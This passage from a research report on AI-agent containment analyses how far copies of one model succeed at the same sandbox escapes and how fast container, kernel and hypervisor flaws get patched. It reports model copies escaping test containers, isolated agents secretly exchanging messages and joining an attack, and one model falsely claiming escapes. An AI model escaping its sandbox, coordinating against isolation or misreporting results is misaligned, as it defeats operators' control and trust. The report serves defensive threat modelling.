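When success rates are low, doubling them helps an attacker about as much as doubling the number of copies, so an attacker with a thousand copies could get a similar gain by running a thousand more. The hint also saves tokens, which makes it somewhat more valuable than that. But the researchers' hints were always correct, whereas a copy might report a flaw that isn't there. DeepSeek-R1, which often claimed escapes that had not happened, would have sent many false reports.

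Passing on a finished exploit should save much more, because the other copies no longer have to develop one. None of the experiments measured how much. Marchand and colleagues gave models working scripts only to check that the tasks were solvable, and did not report success rates. In the Firefox tests, Xiao and colleagues started each exploit attempt from a crash that an earlier run had produced. No comparison group attacked the same flaws without a crash to start from, so the results don't show how much time the crash saved.

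Lee Jia Jie's Linux kernel exploit, which ran in under two minutes, gives some idea of how much time reusing an exploit saves on identical hosts. To measure the saving on slightly different hosts, researchers could give some copies an exploit built for one host and time how long they take to make it work on another, while other copies attempt the second host with no help. Until someone does this, estimates of how fast an exploit can spread through a mixed fleet will depend on a guess about the time needed to adapt it.

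Sharing between copies matters most for flaws that few copies can exploit alone. Mythos Preview exploited five of the ten patchable flaws in every run, so blocking messages between its copies would do little to protect a host with one of those five.

Agents share findings when they can. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported that in July 2026 about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were meant to be isolated from each other exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined one attack. More than one model took part, so the incident is evidence that agents communicate but provides little evidence on whether identical copies behave alike.

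### Programs that people wrote separately

Copies of one model may succeed and fail together because they have the same weights, or because some flaws are harder than others for everyone. If difficulty is the main cause, switching to a different model will make little difference. The experiment with 27 separately written programs helps distinguish these causes because different people wrote the programs and were told not to discuss the work.

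Knight and Leveson describe the set-up in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that uses radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version had to pass 200 random test cases before it entered the main trial of a million cases. Six versions never failed in the trial, and 23 of the 27 were right in more than 99.9% of cases.

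Two or more programs nevertheless failed together on 1,255 cases. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates would have produced only about 126 such cases. In two cases, eight programs failed at once.

Many of the shared mistakes came from the mathematics of the problem. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when the computer rounds its numbers. Some programmers overlooked one of the two ways three points can lie on a straight line. A preliminary analysis found that every shared fault appeared in programs from both universities, so shared teaching is unlikely to be the main explanation.

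Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of building systems from several versions of a program, and some of his former students disputed the result. They argued that the students who wrote the programs had worked too casually and tested too little, and that a more rigorous process would have removed most of the shared faults. They also said their own experiments had given different results.

Knight and Leveson pointed out in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that their programs failed less often than those in the critics' experiments with published failure rates. They could find no evidence that the main experiment cited against them had tested for independence. A later NASA-led study, which used 20 programs and a method close to the one the critics recommended, also found that failures were not independent. John Kelly, one of the critics, was on that team.

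The reply is one side's account of the dispute, but the NASA result strongly supports it. The critics were right that a small program written by students may not represent industrial software, and the original paper limits its conclusion to the problem it used. People with different training, working separately, still tended to fail in the same places, and this is the useful result for sandboxes.

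Knight and Leveson add that programs often failed on the same case because of faults that looked unrelated, sometimes in different parts of the code. Two attacking models might likewise both fail to exploit a flaw, one because it misunderstands the trigger and the other because it can't get past a later defence.

### Programs written by different models

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. They used the original specification with 23 models, five agent systems and three programming languages. Of the 69 resulting programs, 48 passed the 200 entry tests and were then run on a million test cases.

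Two or more of these programs failed together in 429 cases, compared with about 115 expected if their failures were independent. The failures clustered around a few bugs, which appeared in programs from different agent systems and in different languages. Ron and colleagues traced many of them to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification.

The AI-written programs failed together 3.7 times as often as independence predicts, and the students' programs about ten times as often. This ratio depends on how often each program fails, so the lower figure does not show that models are more diverse than people. The results of voting among three programs suggest the opposite. Voting reduced failures by a factor of ten or more for the students' programs, but only by a factor of three for the AI-written programs, from an average of 387 per million cases to 131.

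Combining different models seems to help more than combining copies of one. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) compared the two directly in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, using twelve models and 224 contest-style programming problems. They calculated how much majority voting would improve reliability if the programs failed independently, and how much of that improvement voting achieved.

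Groups of three programs achieved 43% of the possible improvement, and groups of five achieved 44%. Groups whose programs all came from the same model achieved less than 30%. In absolute terms, voting among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91.

The choice of model mattered much more than the programming language or the style of prompt. Operators or attackers who want copies of one model to make different mistakes may therefore gain little by rewording the prompt. Giving each copy a different part of the code to search, as Anthropic did, is a bigger change than Nogueira and colleagues tested and probably works better.

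### When different models make the same mistake

Models from different companies also make similar mistakes outside programming. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards. For questions that both models in a pair got wrong, they counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer, average | Expected by chance |
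|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

Pairs of models from the same company agreed more often, by about 7 percentage points on the first leaderboard and 2 on the second. More accurate models also agreed more with each other, even when they had different developers and designs. If that trend holds for exploits, the benefit of mixing models will shrink as they improve. But these models are now old, and choosing the same wrong answer on a quiz is only loosely related to missing the same flaw.

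Some pairs of models made almost identical mistakes. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between the two. An operator who buys models from two companies for diversity could get very little of it and would have no easy way to find out.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models failed on a question, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, worse than the best single model at 90.5%. But at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%, so using several models can still help someone who is able to tell which answer is correct.

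A defender who has to combine the models' answers gets the 84.3% result, while an attacker who can test each exploit gets closer to the 98.4%. Trying all 15 models left 1.6% of questions unsolved, compared with 9.5% for the best model alone. Running the best model several times would be a fairer comparison, and might have produced some of the same gain.

The container results suggest a smaller gain. Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 come from different companies, but Opus 4.5 escaped at least once on all nine tasks where GPT-5 did, and on one more. On a randomly chosen task, two copies of Opus 4.5 both escape about 48% of the time. When GPT-5 replaces one copy, both still escape about 48% of the time. If the two models' successes were independent, the figure would be about 25%.

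The later models overlap in a similar way. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 Pro each solved 14 tasks at least once, and together they solved 15. GPT-5.5 solved the same 15 by itself. An attacker running all three would have solved no more tasks than with GPT-5.5 alone, though some tasks would have taken fewer attempts.

SandboxEscapeBench probably overstates how similar the models are. Its tasks range from mistakes that an expert could exploit in minutes to kernel flaws that take hours, so any two capable models will succeed or fail together on many of them. A set of equally difficult flaws would be a better test. The tasks also use old, well-documented flaws, and models from different companies may have been trained on the same descriptions of them.

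### How often people find the same flaw

Overlap between searchers also affects how long an unreported flaw stays secret. In 2017, RAND, a US research organisation, studied a private collection of zero-day exploits and estimated that outsiders discover about 5.7% of the underlying flaws within a year. The same year, Herr, Schneier and Morris examined over 4,300 flaws, mostly in browsers and phone software, and found that at least two people independently discovered 15% to 20% of them within a year.

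The two estimates differ partly because they measure different things. RAND checked which flaws in a secret collection had become public, while Herr and colleagues looked for repeated reports of flaws that vendors already knew about. Many people look for flaws in popular browsers, so repeated reports are more likely there. The difference matters to someone who wants to keep an exploit for years. At 5.7% a year, about 75% of flaws would still be secret after five years, but at 20% only about a third would be.

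Both estimates predate AI tools that can search code. In 2026, eleven people reportedly found the same flaw within six weeks, which would have been remarkable at either earlier rate. One case cannot show how common this has become, because a flaw found by eleven people attracts more attention than the many found by only one. The case is consistent with Carlini and colleagues' decision to give each copy of Mythos Preview a different file so that the copies would not keep finding the same flaw.

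If attackers and defenders use the same model, their searches are likely to turn up many of the same flaws, so a defender who runs the model first could fix much of what an attacker would find with it. This works best for flaws the model finds nearly every time. If the model finds a flaw only once in a thousand runs, a defender who makes a few runs will probably miss it, and an attacker who makes thousands could easily find it later.

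## Measured patching times for container and Linux kernel flaws

A defender who finds a flaw before attackers do still has to get the fix running on every host. In recent cases, fixed container runtimes reached the main distributions within about a week of the announcement, and much of the remaining delay came from replacing or restarting hosts. A Linux kernel fix can take months to reach a distribution, and operators have nothing to install until it does.

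### Container runtimes before the announcement

The maintainers of runc, the runtime behind Docker, Kubernetes and similar systems, warn distributors privately before announcing a serious flaw. *Leaky Vessels* (Smith, 2024) gives the timeline for CVE-2024-21626, a runc flaw that lets an attacker escape a container. A researcher at the security company Snyk found it in the week of 20 November 2023 and reported it on 11 December. The maintainers sent patches to vendors on 17 January 2024 and released the fixed version on 31 January. Docker, Ubuntu, Google Cloud and AWS released updates the same day, and Red Hat published its bulletin, *RHSB-2024-001 Leaky Vessels* (2024), a day later.

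NVIDIA's Container Toolkit, which gives containers access to graphics processors, has had similar flaws. Wiz, a cloud security company, reported the two in the table below. In *runc container breakouts via procfs writes* (Sarai, 2025), a runc maintainer announced three more runc flaws.

| Flaw | Maintainers or vendors knew by | Fix announced | Private period |
|---|---|---|---|
| runc, CVE-2024-21626 | 11 December 2023 | 31 January 2024 | 51 days |
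| NVIDIA toolkit, CVE-2024-0132 | 1 September 2024 | 26 September 2024 | 25 days |
| NVIDIA toolkit, CVE-2025-23266 | 17 May 2025 | 15 July 2025 | 59 days |
| runc, three flaws | 16 October 2025 | 5 November 2025 | At least 20 days |

Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* gives the 17 May date for a report made at the Pwn2Own hacking competition. The Zero Day Initiative (2025), which runs the competition, says NVIDIA received the report on 5 June, which would shorten the private period to 40 days.

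During the private period, every affected host is exposed to anyone else who finds the flaw. Sarai credits two people with independently finding one of the 2025 runc flaws. The maintainers already knew this kind of attack was possible and had discussed it at conferences as future work. A model searching the same code could plausibly have found the flaw too.

Switching to another runtime might not have helped. Sarai believed that crun and youki, two alternatives to runc, had similar flaws, and he called the mistakes very easy to make. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, programmers working separately also made the same mistakes as each other.

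Not every agent could use these flaws. The 2025 runc attacks require the attacker to start a container with particular settings or build a container image, and the NVIDIA attacks that Wiz describes require control of the image. An agent confined to one running container usually can't do either, but a coding agent that builds and tests images may be able to do both. Many agent sandboxes also have no graphics processor, because the model runs elsewhere.

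Researchers sometimes hold back an exploit to give operators time to patch. *CVE-2019-5736* (Sarai, 2019) announced the patch for a runc flaw on 11 February 2019 and scheduled the exploit code for release on 18 February. Wiz kept its first account of CVE-2024-0132 vague for an extended period while NVIDIA and cloud providers fixed the flaw. But it published a working exploit for CVE-2025-23266 two days after NVIDIA's bulletin. Withholding an exploit gains operators less time if attackers have a model that can write one from the patch. Mythos Preview wrote one of its more complicated Linux exploits in less than a day.

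### From a fixed runtime to a patched host

After the November 2025 announcement, some operators finished patching almost at once. PFCP's *[Report] Mitigation complete for runc vulnerabilities* (2025) shows that this cloud provider upgraded all its Kubernetes clusters on the day of disclosure. Ubuntu's *USN-7851-1* (2025) is dated 4 November, a day before the maintainers' public announcement. Red Hat (2025) published one runc update on 8 November and another on 12 November.

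At AWS, the date depended on the service. AWS's *CVE-2025-31133, CVE-2025-52565, CVE-2025-52881* (2025) gives the following schedule.

| AWS service | Fixed software available | Remaining step |
|---|---|---|
| ECS Fargate containers | 5 November | New tasks use the fix automatically |
| Kubernetes hosts that customers manage | 5 November | Customers replace or upgrade the hosts |
| EKS Auto Mode (managed Kubernetes) | 5 November | AWS replaces the hosts |
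| Default image for AWS Batch | 12 November | Customers replace their computing environments |
| SageMaker notebooks | 17 November | Customers restart the notebooks |
| SageMaker HyperPod clusters | 25 November | Customers update the clusters |

Parts of SageMaker, AWS's machine-learning service, took longest to patch in 2025. AWS said new or restarted endpoints would have the fix from 25 November, 20 days after the runc release. SageMaker patching had been faster in 2024, when AWS promised in *CVE-2024-21626* (2024) to patch even live model endpoints by 7 February, a week after that year's runc release.

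The size of the 2025 fix may explain some of the difference. It contained more than 20 patches and made deep changes to runc. Vendors that tested an early version found that it could stop some containers from starting, and Sarai added two corrections late in the private period. Operators have good reason to delay installing such an update everywhere until they have tested it.

Most of AWS's dates are when a fix became available, which is the earliest that many hosts could have been safe. AWS says it does not use containers to isolate customers from each other, so the exposure falls on customers who rely on containers to separate their own workloads, as an operator of many agents might.

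Even within one managed service, the wait for a fix can depend on the host's operating system. On 18 June 2026, Google Cloud and AWS published bulletins on five flaws in containerd, a program that manages containers and calls runc to start them. AWS's *Issue with containerd CRI Plugin* (2026) rates one of them 8.8 out of 10 for severity. Google Cloud's *Security bulletins* (2026) reports that by 20 June, fixes for Google's own host image were ready for two recent Kubernetes versions, but those for its Ubuntu image were still pending.

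### Counts of exposed systems, and a fix that failed

After the runc flaw was announced in 2019, GuidePoint Security's *vSOC SPOT Report* cited a scan that found about 4,000 Docker daemons exposed to the internet. The scan could not reach hosts behind a firewall, where most agent sandboxes probably run.

Wiz estimated that CVE-2024-0132 affected over 35% of cloud environments. Ten months later, it estimated that CVE-2025-23266 affected about 37%, according to *A critical flaw in NVIDIA's toolkit allows AI container escapes* (Çıtak, 2025). Wiz sells cloud security, and its announcements give no sample or counting method. An environment may also contain one host or many. Since both flaws affected nearly every version of NVIDIA's toolkit then in use, the percentages mostly reflect how common the toolkit was. Measuring patching speed would require counting the same systems again some weeks later.

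Such a count can also be wrong if the fix doesn't work. NVIDIA patched CVE-2024-0132 on 26 September 2024, but a container could still reach the host's files, according to Trend Micro's *Incomplete NVIDIA Patch to CVE-2024-0132 Exposes AI Infrastructure and Data*. The default set-up remained vulnerable up to version 1.17.3. The remaining flaw has its own entry from INCIBE, the Spanish cybersecurity institute, *CVE-2025-23359* (2025), which gives a publication date of 12 February 2025 and lists 1.17.4 as the first fixed version.

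That was 139 days after the first patch. An operator who installed the September version the day it came out and then stopped checking could have reported that 0% of its hosts were unpatched, while every host using the default set-up was still vulnerable. An attacker could have found the remaining weakness by reviewing the patch closely, as Trend Micro's researchers did.

runc had a similar problem for longer. One of its 2025 flaws bypassed a protection that the maintainers had added for a flaw catalogued in 2019. Sarai calls that protection "fairly limited" and says the maintainers were working on a better one when the flaw became public.

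### How long kernel fixes take to reach distributions

Kernel developers normally add a fix first to mainline, the main version of Linux. Other maintainers then copy it into long-term support (LTS) branches, which receive fixes for years but no new features. Distributions such as Ubuntu take most of their fixes from these branches, so a fix can be delayed both before it reaches an LTS branch and before a distribution releases it to users.

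Academics have measured this delay without relying on data from a security vendor's customers. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) examined 584,000 code changes across LTS branches and eight distributions in *An Investigation of Patch Porting Practices of the Linux Kernel Ecosystem*. For each fix that a distribution eventually adopted, they counted the days between its appearance in mainline and in the distribution's source code.

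| Kernel source | Fixes still missing |
|---|---|
| Fedora and Arch | Almost none after 100 days |
| Newest LTS branches | About 5% after 100 days |
| Older LTS branches | 15% to 25% after 100 days |
| Amazon Linux 2 and Android | About 20% after 100 days |
| SUSE Linux Enterprise | About 20% after 300 days |

These figures understate the problem in one way, because a fix that a distribution never adopts has no delay to measure and is left out of the results. Some missing fixes are harmless, however, because the distribution may not include the faulty code.

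Fedora and Arch patch quickly because they move to a new major kernel version every two or three months, which also brings in every new mainline bug. The Amazon Linux 2 branches took on only 5% to 11% of new mainline bugs. A Fedora host is therefore less exposed to attackers who study old patches, but may be more exposed to those who search new code for unknown flaws.

Many long delays began when a fix was overlooked. Li and colleagues found that 30% of fixes reached the LTS branches out of order, after fixes that were newer in mainline. Half of these late fixes took more than 100 days, while all the fixes that arrived in order took less than 80. Authors can label a fix to identify the change that caused the bug or to flag the fix for LTS maintainers. In the 5.15 branch, 81% of the fixes that arrived in order had such a label, compared with 26% of those that arrived out of order.

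Staffing also affected patching times. Ubuntu 18.04 went 144 days without taking a batch of fixes from the LTS branches, and one Oracle kernel went 233 days. Ubuntu's maintainers told the researchers that the company had been busy with other important work.

The study covers all bug fixes, but distributions treat known security flaws more urgently. During idle periods like the 144-day gap, Ubuntu's maintainers added fixes for catalogued flaws individually, at a rate of 1.7 a day, up from 0.58 at other times. A catalogued flaw will often be fixed sooner than the times in the table. The table may be a better guide for fixes that nobody has labelled as security-related, which an attacker with a capable model can also look for.

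*Patch-to-PoC* (2026), which tests how well AI agents reproduce known kernel flaws, cites earlier research on delays in security patching. It reports that the usual delay is dozens of days and that distributions sometimes overlook a security patch for more than half a year.

### Why a median can mislead

Li and colleagues' results are detailed enough to sketch how the share of fixes missing from the LTS branches falls over time, though not the share of hosts left unpatched. On day 0, when a fix appears in mainline, all fixes are missing. At least 23% are still missing on day 50, because 30% of all fixes arrive out of order and 78% of those take 50 days or more. By day 80, every fix that arrives in order is present, and between 15% and 23% of all fixes are missing. On day 100, about 15% are missing, compared with about 5% in the newest branches.

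A median describes only one point on such a curve. Android takes about 78% of its LTS fixes within a day of their reaching the LTS branch, so its median delay is at most one day. The other 22% take much longer, and an attacker with an exploit ready on day three can still attack any serious flaw those fixes address. Amazon Linux 2 takes all of its LTS fixes within 25 days. Android probably has fewer fixes missing than Amazon on day three, but it has more missing on day 60.

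For a single flaw, the curve for hosts has a different shape. If all the hosts run one distribution, they all stay vulnerable until that distribution has the fix, and then the vulnerable share falls as the operator replaces them. Suppose the fix reaches the distribution 30 days after it lands in the mainline kernel, and the operator needs another 21 days to replace all the hosts. An attacker who uses the mainline fix to build an exploit by day three can attack the whole fleet for 27 days, and a shrinking part of it for another 21.

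### Restarts, live patches and short-lived hosts

Installing a kernel fix usually means restarting the host because the running kernel keeps track of every process, open file and network connection in its own memory. A new kernel may arrange that information differently, so it can't use the old kernel's records directly.

Live patching loads a corrected copy of a faulty kernel function and redirects calls to the copy. This works well when the fix adds a missing check to one function, as many security fixes do. It is difficult or impossible when the fix changes the layout of data already in memory, or code that runs only during startup. Live kernel patches also don't fix runc or containerd, which are separate programs.

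Distributors must prepare live patches for each kernel version they support, and they generally do so only for flaws they consider serious. A flaw rated moderate, as Red Hat rated XBOW's kernel flaw, could therefore go without a live patch. A live patch can't arrive before the distributor has the fix, so it removes the wait for a restart but none of the earlier delays.

Instead of patching a running host, operators can replace it with one that starts from a new image, as AWS does in EKS Auto Mode. By default, AWS begins replacing hosts as soon as a fixed image is available. Even if a customer has limited these replacements, each host gets the fix within 21 days of the host's launch.

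If hosts have a maximum age of L days and their launch dates are evenly spread, the unpatched share t days after the new image becomes available is 1 − t/L, until it reaches zero.

| Maximum host age | Unpatched after 1 day | After 3 days | After 7 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 7 days | 86% | 57% | 0% |
| 21 days | 95% | 86% | 67% |
| 90 days | 99% | 97% | 92% |

A 21-day limit on host lifetime removes the long tail of slow patching but does little against an exploit that is ready in a day. A one-day limit helps with both, and it may be practical for many agents, since even the long attempts in the escape experiments took hours. The benefit depends on the operator building a patched image promptly, because replacing a host with another copy of the old image fixes nothing.

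Hosts can be replaced without interrupting running tasks. For one of its container services, AWS started new tasks only on patched hosts. With this method, an old host stays exposed until its last task finishes, so a single agent running for a month could keep a vulnerable host in use for that long.

### The number of kernel flaws in 2026

Frequent replacement matters more as the number of flaws grows. Depthfirst, which sells AI-based security tools, counted 5,976 Linux kernel flaws published since the start of 2026, according to Cybernews. That is roughly 20 to 25 a day. The count overstates the danger, because kernel developers give a catalogue entry to almost any bug fix that might affect security. Many of the flaws are in drivers or features that a given host doesn't use, and others may be unreachable from inside a container.

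Suppose only 1% of these flaws, about 60, allow an escape from an ordinary container, and they appeared at random over nine months. An operator who patches each one seven days after publication would have at least one unpatched on about 79% of days. Patching after one day would reduce that to about 20%. The 1% is a guess, and both results assume that a fix is available when each flaw is published.

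That assumption may be too generous. Depthfirst claims that the major distributions are far behind in copying fixes and that production systems have a "massive backlog of unpatched bugs". Cybernews gives one example but no count of the backlog. Depthfirst disclosed CVE-2026-80521, a kernel flaw that allows container escapes, in August and later said that the latest release of Ubuntu 26.04 still lacked the fix. One example can't establish the size of the backlog, and Depthfirst has a commercial interest in the warning. Li and colleagues' older data make long delays believable but don't show that they have grown.

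Some hosts need a particular kernel fix less urgently than others. On 1 May 2026, Google Cloud told customers with standard Kubernetes clusters to upgrade their hosts because of a kernel flaw that could give an attacker higher privileges. Clusters in its more restricted Autopilot mode were unaffected by default but might be vulnerable if the customer had loosened the restrictions. Clusters using GKE Sandbox, which is based on gVisor, were also unaffected.

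## Measured patching times for hypervisor flaws

Large cloud providers can patch a hypervisor flaw before it becomes public. Many organisations that run their own servers take months, and some never patch. An operator of AI agents that rents virtual machines relies on the cloud provider to patch the hypervisor, but one that runs its own servers has to patch it itself.

### Servers that organisations run themselves

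Much of the public data concerns ESXi, a VMware hypervisor that runs directly on a server's hardware. On 4 March 2025 Broadcom, which owns VMware, disclosed and patched three flaws: CVE-2025-22224, CVE-2025-22225 and CVE-2025-22226. An attacker with administrator rights inside a virtual machine can combine them to escape to the host.

The Shadowserver Foundation, a non-profit that scans the internet for vulnerable machines, found 41,450 exposed servers that day and 37,322 the next, according to Cybersecurity Dive. SecurityWeek's *Exploit for VMware Zero-Day Flaws Likely Built a Year Before Public Disclosure* (2026) reports that over 30,000 could still be vulnerable ten months later. heise online's *VMware ESXi, Fusion, Workstation* (2025) gives Shadowserver's counts for another ESXi escape flaw, which Broadcom patched in July 2025.

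| Flaw | First count | Later count | Days between | Still exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-22224 | 41,450 on 4 March 2025 | 37,322 on 5 March 2025 | 1 | 90% |
| CVE-2025-22224 | 41,450 on 4 March 2025 | Over 30,000 on 8 January 2026 | 310 | About 72% |
| CVE-2025-41236 | 17,238 on 19 July 2025 | 16,439 on 11 August 2025 | 23 | 95% |

On these servers, an exploit that takes three weeks to develop reaches almost as many hosts as one that takes a day. An attacker running many AI agents in parallel therefore gains little from finishing sooner.

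Some customers could not patch promptly because a fault in Broadcom's support portal stopped them from downloading the March patches, Cybersecurity Dive reports. Others run versions that no longer get patches. Germany's federal security office found about 2,500 ESXi management interfaces open to the internet in January 2026, according to heise online's *BSI warns of many vulnerable VMware ESXi servers in the network* (2026). Of these, 60% ran unsupported versions and another 31% lacked recent patches. The office had been notifying network operators about such systems for two years.

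### Attacks on old and new ESXi flaws

Attackers had exploited the March 2025 flaws before Broadcom disclosed them. *The Great VM Escape*, by the security company Huntress, describes a December 2025 intrusion in which the attackers used a set of ESXi escape tools. A file path dates one component, which only communicates with a host after an escape, to 2 November 2023. SecurityWeek says timestamps date the exploit itself to about February 2024, roughly a year before the patch.

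Huntress has only moderate confidence that the tools use these three flaws, and an attacker can forge a timestamp. If the dates are right, every affected host was exposed for that year, no matter how quickly its owner installed patches.

The exploit supports 155 ESXi builds, from version 5.1 to 8.0, and fails on any other. Its developer evidently adapted it to these builds in advance, so running a mixture of versions would have given an organisation little protection. Huntress stopped the intrusion, which it thinks might have ended in ransomware. Paganini (2026) reports in *CVE-2025-22225 in VMware ESXi now used in active ransomware attacks* that by 4 February 2026, 11 months after the patch, the US cybersecurity agency CISA had confirmed that ransomware gangs were using one of the three flaws.

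Criminals have also profited from much older flaws. The ESXiArgs ransomware began spreading on 3 February 2023, probably through CVE-2021-21974, which VMware had patched in February 2021. Recorded Future's *ESXiArgs Ransomware Targets Publicly-Exposed ESXi OpenSLP Servers* cites reports of at least 2,000 infected hosts over the first weekend and a scan that found up to 8,000. Corvus Insurance's *ESXi Ransomware Campaign* (2023) puts the number at about 3,800. Austin and Ellzey (2023), in *ESXWhy*, observed 1,994 infected hosts on 13 February. Researchers counted on different days with different methods, and owners were probably disconnecting infected servers in the meantime.

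Some servers remained vulnerable even after an attack. The Record's *More than 18,500 ESXi servers still vulnerable to VMware bug* (2023) reports that a second version of the ransomware infected 1,252 servers, 1,168 of which had been infected before.

The ESXiArgs attackers came in over the network and did not need to escape from a virtual machine. Their success is evidence of slow patching, but not of how easy or hard it is to escape.

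### What internet scans see and miss

Rapid7's *Nearly 19,000 ESXi Servers Still Vulnerable to CVE-2021-21974* (2023) reports at least 18,581 vulnerable servers a week into the ESXiArgs attacks. The security company identified ESXi servers by their certificates, removed likely decoys and compared each server's build number with a list of vulnerable builds.

A build number does not show whether the owner has switched off the vulnerable feature. A falling count can also mean owners took servers offline instead of patching them. Some changes have no obvious cause. Shadowserver's count for the July 2025 flaw dropped to 12,544 on 31 July and then returned to its earlier level. BornCity's *Over 37,000 VMware ESXi servers vulnerable via CVE-2025-22224* (2025) reports a similar fall and rise in the first days of March.

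Counts of vulnerable servers can differ widely between scanners. In March 2025, SecurityWeek reported that Shadowserver had found over 41,000 vulnerable servers, while Netlas, another scanning service, had found only about 7,000. Shadowserver's July count also started at less than half its March count, although a server that never got the March patch would normally lack the July one too, so the July count may leave out old versions. Comparing two counts for the same flaw from the same scanner is safer than comparing totals across scanners or flaws.

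These scans also miss every host behind a firewall. The German office says that ESXi management interfaces should generally not be on the internet, so the scans mostly find servers with careless owners, and the true unpatched share is probably lower than the table suggests. But some owners may postpone patches because they trust the firewall, which doesn't stop an agent already running inside a virtual machine.

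### Hypervisor escapes disclosed in 2026

Researchers disclosed several escapes in 2026. Three of the six in the table below are in KVM, the hypervisor built into the Linux kernel. QEMU supplies simulated devices to many virtual machines that run on KVM.

| Escape | Software | Dates in 2026 | Found by |
|---|---|---|---|
| QEMU and UTM escape | QEMU, and a Mac and iPhone program based on it | Published 28 April | AI models working with human experts |
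| ITScape | KVM on Arm processors | Published in June | Hyunwoo Kim |
| Januscape | KVM on Intel and AMD processors | Fixed 19 June, published 6 July | Hyunwoo Kim |
| Zapscape | KVM on Intel and AMD processors | Fixed 21 July, published after an embargo | Hyunwoo Kim |
| CVE-2026-47876 | VMware ESX | Patched 29 July | Nguyen Hoang Thach |
| CVE-2026-59346 | VMware Workstation and Fusion, for desktop computers | Patched by 7 September | Not stated |

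Only the first of these is clearly an AI discovery. Calif's *MAD Bugs*, a series on flaws found with AI, pairs leading models with human experts, so it is hard to judge how much of the work the models did. Kim's *Zapscape* does not mention AI, and neither does Broadcom's *VMSA-2026-0006* (2026), which covers the ESX flaw. Either researcher may still have used AI. ThaiCERT's *Broadcom Patches Critical VM Escape Vulnerability in VMware Workstation and Fusion* (2026) says the desktop flaw has no workaround, so owners can only update.

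The ESX flaw is probably the one a researcher demonstrated at the Pwn2Own competition in Berlin. CipherWatch's *VMware ESXi Zero-Day* (2026) reported on 16 May that Broadcom had received the details and had 90 days to fix it. If it is the same flaw, Broadcom took at least 74 days to release a fix, and nobody could patch until then.

Januscape has the most complete timeline. The flaw had been in Linux for 16 years when kernel developers fixed it in the mainline source on 19 June, according to SecurityWeek. Kim published a working exploit 17 days later.

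| Date in 2026 | Januscape fix |
|---|---|
| 19 June | Kernel developers add the fix to mainline |
| 6 July | Kim publishes the flaw and an exploit; Talos Linux has no patched image |
| 11 July | Ubuntu's fixes are still pending |
| 20 to 27 July | Fixes arrive for several Amazon Linux kernels |

Talos Linux is an operating system for Kubernetes hosts. Cozystack's *Fixing CVE-2026-53359 (Januscape) and CVE-2026-46113 on Talos Linux* (2026) says that Talos users could at first reduce their exposure only by disabling nested virtualisation, which lets a virtual machine run other virtual machines. Ubuntu's *Januscape Linux vulnerability mitigations available* gave the same advice and warned that it could disrupt legitimate work. For example, an operator who runs microVMs inside larger virtual machines would lose the microVMs. According to Amazon Linux's *CVE-2026-53359* (2026), two Amazon Linux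 2 kernels were still waiting for a fix after others had received one.

Self-managed hosts running these distributions were therefore exposed to a public exploit for two to three weeks before their owners could install a fix. An attacker who had noticed the mainline fix could have started on 19 June, a month before the first Amazon Linux fix.

The attacker needs root privileges in the guest. Customers who rent a virtual machine usually have them, and an agent might too. An agent without them would need a second flaw to gain them. The Hacker News (2026) reports that Kim had published such a flaw in May, called Dirty Frag, which gives root on most major distributions.

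### How few escapes are on record

Of these flaws, only the three from March 2025 have a public record of attackers using them to escape. The others are known only from demonstrations. Kim, for instance, ran the Zapscape exploit on a simulated AMD processor and says that adapting it to a real cloud host would take more work but would not be difficult. An Amazon researcher reported a KVM flaw on 4 March 2026. The report on this flaw that Openwall (2026) published on 30 March shows a guest corrupting the host's memory, which might help an attacker to escape, but it does not show an escape.

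There are too few cases to say how long attackers typically take to turn a hypervisor fix into an escape, or what share of hypervisor flaws they ever use. The small number of known cases also doesn't show that escapes are rare. Security researcher Kevin Beaumont said in March 2025, according to Cybersecurity Dive, that owners cannot run their usual detection tools on ESXi, so an attacker on the host is outside all monitoring. If Huntress has the dates right, the exploit existed for about 22 months before the company found it.

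### How providers patch before publication

Cloud providers often learn of a flaw before the public does. In its *Security policy*, the Xen Project asks anyone who finds a flaw in Xen, its open-source hypervisor, to report it privately. The project's security team then agrees an embargo date with the finder, before which nobody may publish the details. Organisations on a pre-disclosure list receive the details during the embargo so that they can patch first. The project chooses these organisations by public criteria, and they include large cloud providers.

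The best-known test of this system was XSA-108, a Xen flaw that let a guest crash the host or read some of its memory, but not fully escape. EC2 ran on Xen at the time, and Amazon had to restart some hosts. AWS told customers in its *EC2 Maintenance Update* that the work would affect less than 10% of the fleet and had to be finished by 1 October 2014, when the flaw would become public.

| Date in 2014 | XSA-108 at Amazon |
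|---|---|
| By 24 September | Amazon starts telling customers about the restarts |
| 25 September | Outsiders guess that XSA-108 is the reason |
| 26 September, 02:00 UTC | Restarts begin |
| 30 September | Amazon completes the restarts |
| 1 October | The Xen project publishes the flaw |

AWSInsider's *AWS To Fix Xen Bug with Reboot* (2014) gives the restart window as just under five days. AWS's *EC2 Maintenance Update II* says the last restarts finished late on 30 September, only hours before publication. Amazon had no unpatched hosts when outsiders first saw the fix.

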